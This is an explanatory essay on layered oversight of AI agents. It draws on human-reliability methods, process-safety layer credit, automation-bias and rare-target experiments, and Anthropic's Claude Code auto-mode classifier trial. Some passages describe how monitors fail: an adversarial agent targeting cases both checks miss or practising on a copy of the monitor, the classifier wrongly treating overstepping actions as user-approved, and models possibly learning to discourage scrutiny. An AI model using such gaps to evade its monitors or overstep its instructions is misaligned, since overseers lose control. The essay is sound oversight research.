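The number also doesn't explain why the checks fail together. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, a guide to a later method based partly on THERP, Whaley and Kelly (2012) trace dependence between larger groups of actions to operators misunderstanding the situation. The operators keep making errors that follow from the misunderstanding until new information corrects it. A slip by someone who understands the situation does not make the next error more likely. The NRC took a similar approach in a 2021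 model based on how a first failure changes the conditions for later actions.

Whaley and Kelly give the example of a reactor that is losing coolant during a shutdown. Operators might disbelieve the falling level on their instruments, but the pumps would eventually start to fail and set off alarms. Whaley and Kelly judge that this would force the operators to think again, so they treat the next step as independent of the earlier error. A different crew or a long delay might not be enough to make the steps independent, because people in the same organisation can share a mistaken belief.

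A reviewer who sees the program's verdict before looking at the case is influenced by it, so the second check is not independent of the first. Hospitals have a similar problem when two nurses check a medicine. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life but can be critical* (2024) cites research by Westbrook and colleagues in which staff complied with mandatory double-checking more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were independent. Counting signatures would have greatly overestimated the protection that the second check added.

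### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Where the reviewer sits in the process matters as much as the reviewer's skill. In an invented example, AI agents attempt 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. The overseeing program misses 10% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It therefore flags 9 dangerous actions and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, or about 109 in total. It passes the other 9,891 or so, including one dangerous action.

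The table shows the average results for several arrangements, assuming the human reviewer has the same two error rates as the automated overseer and the two fail independently.

| Arrangement | Actions a person reviews | Dangerous actions that go ahead | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program blocks everything it flags | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Escalation: a person decides the flagged cases | 109 | 1.9 | 1 |
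| A person reviews everything the program passes | 9,891 | 0.1 | 199 |
| A person samples 300 passed actions afterwards | 300 | 1 | 100 |

Under escalation, the reviewer never sees the dangerous action that the program missed, and can only add to the misses by releasing some of the 9 that the program caught. If the reviewer wrongly releases a tenth of those 9, total misses rise from 1 to 1.9. If the program misses a share m1 of dangerous actions and the reviewer wrongly releases a share m2 of those it catches, the total miss rate is m1 + (1 − m1) × m2, which is always at least as high as the program's own.

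In return, the firm can let 99 of the 100 harmless actions go ahead. Escalation corrects false alarms, which may be reason enough to have it, since users may switch off a program that keeps blocking their work. The firm can also set the program to flag more cases, because reviewers will release the harmless ones. If this lowered the program's miss rate to 1%, total misses would be about 1.1, though the reviewers would have many more cases to read. But reviewers see only the flagged cases, so they can't catch what the program missed.

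Having people review everything the program passes does provide that second chance, and it cuts the expected number of misses from one per batch of this size to one in every ten batches. But the reviewers must search 9,891 actions for a single dangerous one. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 82 hours, compared with 55 minutes for the flagged cases under escalation. The reviewers' own false alarms also raise the number of harmless actions stopped from 100 to 199.

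Even a miss rate of 0.1 is optimistic. It rises to 0.23 with moderate dependence between the layers and to 0.55 with high dependence. People also tend to miss more targets when targets are this rare, so a 10% miss rate measured on a balanced test set would not hold in practice.

Giving a human reviewer the final say on all 10,000 actions would produce 1 miss on average, the same as using the program alone, because the reviewer would catch most of what the program missed but release some of what it caught. To benefit from both, a firm has to let either one block an action and accept the extra false alarms.

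### What a random sample can find

Reviewing a random sample of finished decisions takes far less time than reviewing every decision. If 1% of the program's decisions contain a particular fault, the chance that a sample of 300 includes none of them is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A reviewer who always recognizes the fault therefore has about a 95% chance of finding it. One who overlooks a tenth of the faulty decisions, at random, still has about a 93% chance. A reviewer with the same blind spot as the program, however, would overlook all of them.

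If a reviewer finds no faults in a sample of n decisions, the true fault rate is probably below 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 300 decisions, that means below 1%.

Sampling works much less well for the dangerous action in the example. Only one of the 9,891 actions that the program passed is dangerous, so a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. To show that fewer than one action in 10,000 is dangerous, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 actions and find no dangerous ones. Sampling is better suited to faults that recur, such as a rule that the program misapplies to a whole class of requests. Once reviewers find such a fault, the firm can fix the rule for every later case.

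### How process safety gives credit to a layer

Engineers who design chemical plants and refineries often use layer of protection analysis to decide whether a design has enough safeguards. They multiply how often something goes wrong by each layer's probability of failing when needed. Suppose a pump fails once every ten years, and its failure will cause a fire unless something intervenes. If an operator responding to an alarm fails one time in ten and an automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred, a fire should happen once every 10,000 years.

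The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the operator's alarm uses the same sensor as the shutdown, a broken sensor can disable both, so a cautious analyst leaves the alarm out of the calculation and estimates one fire in 1,000 years.

The first edition of the international standard IEC 61511, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003), requires designers to assess whether layers are independent, physically separate and different enough in kind, and whether a common cause could defeat them. It also bars designers from assuming that a plant's ordinary control system reduces risk by a factor of ten or more, unless they build that system to the stricter requirements for dedicated safety systems. One reason for this limit is that the control system may itself have caused the dangerous situation.

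Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and serves on a committee that develops the standard, explained the later rules in a 2025 podcast. The ceiling is now exactly ten. Designers can credit at most two protective layers that run through the same control system, or one if a failure of that system started the event. Marszal's example is an industrial heater in which a tube may burst if liquid stops flowing through it. The same control system might regulate the flow, sound an alarm when the tube gets hot, and turn down the flame when the flow drops. If a failure of the control system stopped the flow, designers can count either the alarm or the flame control, but not both.

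Sharing a part limits how much protection layers can provide together. According to Marszal, two layers that share only a central processor can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but the shared processor prevents a third layer from raising that to 1,000. If the processor failed one time in 500, for example, the layers that depend on it would together fail at least that often, however many there were. A backup controller that takes over when the main one fails does not count as independent either, because the two share components and the backup may never start if nothing detects the original fault.

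Regulators are similarly cautious about relying on people. HSE, the British safety regulator, says the typical assumption is that an operator who has to act in a well-designed system will fail one time in ten. One failure in a hundred may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and continued monitoring of all three. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm and the operator's response as a single function, normally credited with reducing risk by a factor of up to ten. A company that claims a larger reduction must meet the requirements for a safety system, including those for the sensor, the alarm and the equipment the operator uses to respond.

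HSE's laboratory lists circumstances in which the regulator gives an operator no separate credit, including when the operator relies on the control system's sensor and alarm, uses another layer's equipment to respond, or has other demands on their time (HSL, 2016). Under similar rules for AI, a reviewer who sees only flagged cases would get no credit for catching what the program missed, because the program acts as the reviewer's sensor. A reviewer with separate records and enough time might get credit for a tenfold reduction in risk, which corresponds to the 10% miss rate in the example.

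That factor is a planning assumption from industrial plants. Operators there usually respond to a specific alarm with a rehearsed action, which may be easier than judging whether an unfamiliar command is safe. The more useful lesson for AI is that designers have to show a layer is independent before they count it as added protection.

### Changing behaviour and adversaries

All these calculations treat the miss rates as fixed, but adding a layer can change how people behave. Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, studied human checking in high-hazard industries, including at a British nuclear operator, and found little evidence that it works as well as organisations assume. Checks had become habitual, and staff expected someone else to spot the errors and were reluctant to challenge senior colleagues. Watson and Sides note that one person sometimes does better than two.

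This could happen with an automated overseer. Suppose a firm relaxes the program's rules because a person now reviews what it passes, and the program's miss rate rises from 10% to 20%. If the reviewer trusts the program and misses half of the dangerous actions that get through, the joint miss rate is 10%, the same as before the firm added the reviewer. Users who feel protected may also give their agents more access, which increases the number of dangerous actions. A firm can detect these changes only by measuring the whole arrangement again after people have got used to it.

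The calculations also count every miss equally. A program that blocks nine attempts to delete a spare file and misses one attempt to delete a production database has a miss rate of 10%, but it has prevented very little of the harm. Firms can partly correct for this by calculating separate miss rates for the most serious kinds of action.

Adversaries are a bigger problem, and Bell and Swain exclude sabotage, assuming that everyone at the plant acts in what they believe to be its best interests. An attacker, or an AI agent working against its overseers, will look for the cases that both checks tend to miss. In the earlier example with easy and hard actions, both checks missed 1.8% of actions on average, but an attacker who tried only hard ones would succeed 3.6% of the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance, 20 attempts would make at least one success more likely than not. Halting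 the agent after its first blocked attempt would prevent most of those attempts, but would do much less against an attacker who had already practised on a copy of the program.

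## Experiments on people who check machines

How many dangerous cases a reviewer misses depends partly on the machine they are checking. Psychologists began to measure this in the 1990s, when airlines were adding automatic monitoring to their cockpits. They usually give people an aid that is right most of the time, make it fail at chosen moments, and count how many failures the people notice.

### Automation bias

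*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and displayed the right response. The experimenters told the students that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not.

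The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of those six on average, compared with 3% for students who had only the instruments. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 65% of them even though the correct information was on the same screen. Psychologists call missing an event an omission error and following a wrong instruction a commission error.

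On average, these students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Knowing that a machine makes mistakes is evidently not enough to make people check it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments tended to make more errors of both kinds.

Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to 89 out of 100 events, against 84 for those without it, because the aid helped so much when it was right. A firm that judged such a system by overall accuracy would see an improvement and might never notice how often its staff now missed what the machine missed.

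Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

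Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that holding pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing cues that should have been present but were not, so an operator's honest account of what they checked may be wrong.

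More recent studies have found the same bias in doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly, as reported in the review.

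| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. A real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would probably not stay in use for long, so the figures do not carry over directly to hospitals.

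Training people to use AI does not remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of such training, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half after statistical adjustment. The gap was presumably wider on the three cases with errors, since the average includes the three with unaltered advice.

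No group in that trial worked without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. A simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that it is. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them much less accurate than they were without AI.

### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search artificial X-ray images of baggage. Cutting the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold (Chen and Howe, 2016, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*). In an example from one of Wolfe's talks, a typical searcher misses about four of 20 bags containing guns and knives when they are in a pile of 40, but eight or nine when they are in a pile of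 1,000 (WBUR, 2011).

Searchers who rarely find anything give up sooner and become less willing to call an ambiguous shape a weapon. Some misses may occur because people press "no" by mistake, out of habit. Chen and Howe note that letting people correct their answers can remove the effect in easy searches but not in difficult ones.

The effect also appears in real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the normal workload of 14 specialist radiologists. Half of them showed cancer, but they were spread over nine months, so cancers still made up only about 1% of the images the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic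 were found by all six readers.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways. But radiologists missed more in the clinic, where one would expect them to try harder because they believed a real patient was involved.

Detection depends on how often each kind of target appears, as well as how often targets appear overall. In data from a baggage-screening game, 30 of the 78 banned items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. By analogy, a reviewer who regularly catches risky file deletions could still miss a type of attack that comes up once a year.

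A good automated overseer makes dangerous cases rarer for the person who reviews everything it passes. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the reviewer has one dangerous action to find among about 9,900. With a better program that missed only 1% of dangerous actions, the reviewer would have one to find among about 100,000.

The mammogram figures give a rough idea of how much rarity could raise the joint miss rate. A reviewer might miss 12% of dangerous actions on a balanced test but 30% when they are rare. If a program that screens the actions first misses 10%, the two together would miss 3%, not the 1.2% that the test would suggest. This has the same effect as a dependence of about 0.2 in THERP's equation, even if the program and the reviewer share no blind spots. Dangerous actions, at one in 9,900, would also be far rarer than the cancers were.

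Escalation largely avoids the rarity problem for the cases it sends to a person, because about one in twelve flagged actions in this example is dangerous.

### Less effort behind another checker

People do worse on identical material when they know that a machine has already checked it, and rarity cannot explain the difference. In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 people to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, while the others received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot was reliable but missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for people working after the robot.

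Both groups took their time, looked at almost all of each board and rated their effort as high. The people working after the robot seem to have looked at the defects less attentively. An employer would find this hard to detect, because records of how long each reviewer spent or what they opened would look normal.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each. Some had help from a high-quality AI system, some had help from a lower-quality one, and some worked without AI. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) reports that recruiters with the better AI assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They also put in less effort, spending less time on each CV and being more likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically.

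Adding a second person may not help. In another simulator experiment, Skitka's group had 144 students fly either alone or in pairs. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as those flying alone. The "co-pilots" also had 75 multiplication problems to do, so the experiment tested a busy second checker. Chen and Howe report that in visual search, when one person misses a rare target, a second tends to miss it too.

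### When person and machine decide together

A person who can overrule a machine will improve its decisions only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases. If a reviewer corrects 4 of its 10 errors but also overturns 6 correct answers, 88 of the final decisions are right.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but did modestly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than the better of the two working alone.

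When people were better than the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone, perhaps because the people could tell when to ignore the AI. Adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. Combinations of people and AI also did better at creating content, such as text or images, than at making decisions.

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI systems have since overtaken people at many more tasks, which makes the unfavourable case more common. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that fits the pattern, in which fifty physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant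 difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

Results may improve as physicians learn to use these tools. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks, and other work suggesting larger benefits when physicians have had AI training.

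These studies mostly measure overall accuracy, which is only one goal of oversight. A firm might accept a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy but reliably stops the few errors that would do serious damage. However, the experiments on automation bias give no evidence that people are especially good at spotting those errors.

### Biased recommendations

Lawmakers often expect human overseers to catch discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this expectation with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair.

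The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but the participants' own prejudices still affected them. The centre's report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), adds that in interviews participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

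A reviewer would struggle to detect bias case by case, because a single rejected application may have a legitimate explanation and rarely shows that the system is biased. The pattern becomes visible when someone compares many decisions, which is a job for a human in command rather than the person approving each case.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

**Warnings and training.** In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did training that told students they must verify. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced the share of wrong instructions they followed from 64% to 43%, but didn't help them catch events that the aid failed to announce. People can double-check an instruction when it appears, but to catch an omission they have to keep watching without a prompt.

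An explanation could help a reviewer find a flaw in a recommendation, but it can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in incorrect advice.

Showing reviewers which advice to doubt may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. Half saw a note on ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light showing how three other language models rated its advice on each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light is itself an automated overseer, so it will help least when the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

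A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the machine's answer cannot use the machine's as a starting point. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two similar ones that made people wait for the advice or ask for it. The 199 participants had to replace ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates. Taken together, the three designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, but they did not eliminate it. Participants also disliked the designs that helped them most. Deciding first means doing the whole task by hand, so a firm could probably use it only for a sample of cases or the most serious ones.

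**Planted test cases.** Airports in many countries project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tell the screener immediately afterwards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays of similar shapes. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a T and gave feedback on them, the students found more of the real Ts and still raised very few false alarms.

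The benefit was limited to the kind of target planted, though. When students had to look for either a T or an O and all the planted targets were the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, and did not search more thoroughly. A firm that plants only dangerous file deletions may therefore train its reviewers to look for deletions without making them any better at spotting leaked passwords.

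Chen and Howe had less success with planted targets, which they compared with having two people read every image at about the same workload. Planted targets increased both hits and false alarms but did not clearly improve people's ability to tell targets from harmless images. Only about 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, so the experiments could have missed a modest improvement. The extra hits may still justify the extra false alarms when people review actions that could do irreversible harm.

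Most other attempts to help people find rare targets have failed. Wolfe's group tried seven, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Only inserting bursts of common targets with feedback worked, and this too raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Becker and colleagues report that showing searchers which parts of the image they had not yet looked at did not help either.

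The classic evidence for short shifts comes from Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, in which people watched a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, but alternating half an hour of work with half an hour of rest prevented the decline. Approving an agent's commands requires more thought than watching a pointer, so half an hour may not be the right limit.

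Volume is a problem even in a short session. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with expertise in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to focus on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. These were design workshops, so they show how people experienced the work but not which approach caught the most errors.

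### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Most of these experiments last no more than a few hours. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that over months and years "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising AI agents erodes the attention, judgment and expertise it requires.

The paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own, but it uses earlier research to show that the job of supervising an agent is badly designed. The supervisor is usually also the agent's user, with a task to finish, and has to follow a plan that changes quickly, read long records of the agent's reasoning, and approve one request after another. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who describe this work as stultifying, and a study in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do.

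Much of the evidence for lasting damage is indirect, because it concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervise it. The loss of skill that researchers have measured among doctors is more relevant, but using a diagnostic aid is different from approving an agent's commands all day. Mitchell and colleagues also treat fatigue and loss of skill as parts of one process. The distinction matters in practice because a tired reviewer may recover after a break, while one who has forgotten how to do the work needs practice without the AI.

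Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train models partly on people's approval, and a tired reviewer approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim. Models might then learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny, which would make the next reviewer's job harder. Each link is plausible, and there is separate evidence that people prefer models that agree with them, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show that the loop occurs.

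They consider the objection that people will adapt, as happened with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while the plan is still running. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

Their recommendations include deciding first, planted errors, rotation, enforced breaks and regular work without AI. They do not test these measures, but some could also test their theory. A firm could plant errors of similar difficulty over a year and compare people who supervise agents with colleagues who still do the work themselves. Tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent would not be enough, because a fall could mean either that the reviewers had stopped paying attention or that the agent had improved.

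### Trained staff and real stakes

Trained staff might do better than students in a simulator, who have had only minutes of practice, have no colleagues to ask, have no career at stake, and know that a mistake will not kill anyone. However, the pilots and radiologists were trained too, and in the mammogram study the professionals missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory.

Laboratory tasks could also overstate how well people catch machine errors. To collect enough data in an afternoon, experimenters have to make the machine fail often, as in the trials with physicians, where three of the six recommendations were flawed. Participants who see an error every few minutes have much more reason to stay suspicious than a reviewer whose system has worked for six months, a situation that a short experiment cannot reproduce.

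Trials in real workplaces avoid this difficulty, but researchers cannot ethically test doctors by giving them false advice about real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which specialists received a chatbot's assessment of some patients before seeing them. The researchers could not reliably tell the resulting clinical notes from those of doctors who had received no assessment, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. The trial does not show whether they would have caught a dangerous mistake.

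Evans and colleagues avoided that problem by slipping invented cases into real work. They had to give every image a fictitious identity and keep the results out of official records, and placing the 100 cases took nine months. Commands from an AI agent would be much easier to fake, as long as the software stops a planted command from running if the reviewer approves it.

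## Coding agents: human approval compared with an automated check

Anthropic tested fake commands of this kind in a 2026 trial. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work with a coding agent, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, while the automated overseer in Claude Code's auto mode stopped 937.

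### How auto mode decides

Claude Code takes each action the agent proposes through a fixed series of steps and stops at the first one that settles the matter. Anthropic's documentation gives the order, with some exceptions:

1. The user's own rules come first. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets the action run. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that permits any Python program, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the check.
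2. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder freely, except for a few protected ones. Developers normally keep earlier versions of project files, so they can review and undo these edits later.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, the AI model that serves as the overseer. This includes most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project.
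4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task.

The classifier works in two stages, which Anthropic described in March 2026. A quick filter gives a yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, a slower stage reviews the same material and reasons through the case. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower stage adds little to the overall cost.

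The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasoning or explanations, because a persuasive agent might talk it into a bad decision. It also does not see the files and web pages the agent has read, which could contain hostile instructions. A separate program scans this material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Because the classifier does not rely on the agent's reasoning, it would be unaffected if models stopped writing their reasoning out, as AISI fears they will.

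Because so much is hidden from the classifier, if the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier cannot distinguish whether the agent looked up the job or guessed. When Anthropic showed the classifier more, it got worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions. Its miss rate was lowest when it saw only the agent's actions and not the user's messages, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

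A user can lift some blocks by asking for the action directly. In an example from Anthropic's configuration guide, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. While auto mode is on, a user's request cannot lift a hard denial, such as the ban on sending code or secrets to outside destinations.

Claude Code switches from auto mode to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the action in the prompt. In the March version, an unattended run ended when it reached either limit, but the current version only refuses the blocked action and lets the agent continue.

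### The 17% miss rate

In Anthropic's March tests on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the quick filter wrongly flagged 8.5%, and adding the slower stage reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the slower stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine of them.

The slower stage reviews only the actions the filter flags. Like a human reviewer under escalation, it can correct false alarms but cannot catch dangerous actions the filter missed. Based on the figures, it apparently let through about 11% of the dangerous actions the filter had caught, but cleared about 95% of the false alarms.

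In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, the user might have approved something similar earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate on actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed.

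Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission requests, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved every action carefully. The March tests could not show how many users were that careful.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving the prompt didn't run anything dangerous. The table compares their answers with the classifier's, with the missing cells calculated from the published counts.

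| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught 89% of the commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. The two disagreed on 806 commands, and the classifier was correct on 800 of them, so chance cannot explain the gap.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain this drop, but some of it may also have occurred because the testers who clicked fastest got through the most prompts.

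Fatigue cannot explain why testers missed about 83% of the commands near the start, though. They may have trusted the agent, misunderstood the commands or not cared much about a project that wasn't theirs. Rest breaks alone would probably not have brought them close to the classifier's level.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a commercial reason to want this result. It reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes. The test setting may also have favoured the classifier. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a prompt than a paid tester does. The commands swapped in from outside may have had little to do with the task, which would make them easier for the classifier to catch, since it checks whether the user asked for the action.

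However, higher stakes do not reliably make developers more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents, including 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven types of action, these 65 reported approving without close review more often than the others did. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. These figures are self-reported, and they probably don't overstate the problem because people seldom exaggerate their carelessness.

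The published results also leave out how often the testers and the classifier stopped harmless commands. Someone who rejected every prompt would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false alarm rate from March suggests that the classifier was not blocking everything, but that figure comes from an earlier version and different sessions.

### What a second layer would have added

Based on the counts, requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped an estimated 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The miss rate would have fallen from 11.0% to 10.4%, but someone would have had to answer every prompt.

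The testers did worst where the classifier most needed help. They caught 137 of the 937 commands that it blocked, or 15%, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or 5%. Put another way, they missed 94.8% of the commands that the classifier had missed, compared with 86.4% of all commands. The equation used earlier for THERP's dependence levels then gives:

a = (0.948 − 0.864) / (1 − 0.864) ≈ 0.62

A dependence of 62% is above THERP's level for high dependence. The testers and the classifier did not see each other's answers, so the dependence probably arose because some commands looked less dangerous to both.

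This is a calculation from published counts; the trial did not run the two checks together. It is based on only six commands that people caught and the automated check missed, so the true dependence could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 90%.

Weak reviewing limited the benefit more than dependence did. If the testers had been just as inattentive but fully independent of the classifier, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6, leaving a joint miss rate of 9.5%. Dependence would matter much more with good reviewers. A reviewer who missed 10% of dangerous commands would reduce the joint miss rate to 1.1% if independent, but only to about 7% if the dependence were 62%.

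A real layered system could do worse than the calculation suggests. People may look less closely at a command if they know that a program has already cleared it, as people did with the circuit boards that a robot had inspected. Dangerous commands would also be rarer than one per session.

By the same counts, letting a person overrule the classifier is risky. If the testers had had the final say on the 937 commands it blocked, and had answered as they did in the trial, they would have approved 800. A user who has just seen three blocks in a row would presumably pay more attention than the testers did. Even so, the return to manual approval relies on the weaker of the two checks just when the agent keeps trying actions that the classifier flags as dangerous.

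### Approving plans and approving single actions

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. The figure means little by itself, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. It is more informative when compared with how users respond to the plans the agent presents before it starts work, 39% of which they reject.

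People read plans more carefully than permission prompts, probably because a plan comes up once, before the work begins, and describes in ordinary language something the user already has opinions about. A permission prompt interrupts the user and often contains a line of code that takes effort to understand.

But many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, because a user may turn down a plan to get a different design. The 39% therefore shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous one. A plan also leaves out most of the detail. "Move the customer records to the new database" is a reasonable plan, but the agent could carry it out with a command that deletes the old records first.

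For that reason, approving plans works better alongside a check on actions than in place of one. In Claude Code, a user who approves a plan can let the agent carry it out in auto mode. The person judges whether the agent is doing the right thing, and the classifier checks each command. Because they look at different material, they may be less likely to miss the same problems than two checks on the same command, although nobody has published a test of this.

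*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists plan approval as one of several ways to interrupt users less. It concludes that every such method in commercial use either lets the agent do more unchecked or depends on a correctly configured sandbox. It describes screening actions by risk as the only approach that promises both few interruptions and high security, but reports finding no product that used it. Auto mode, released two months earlier, comes close to being such a product.

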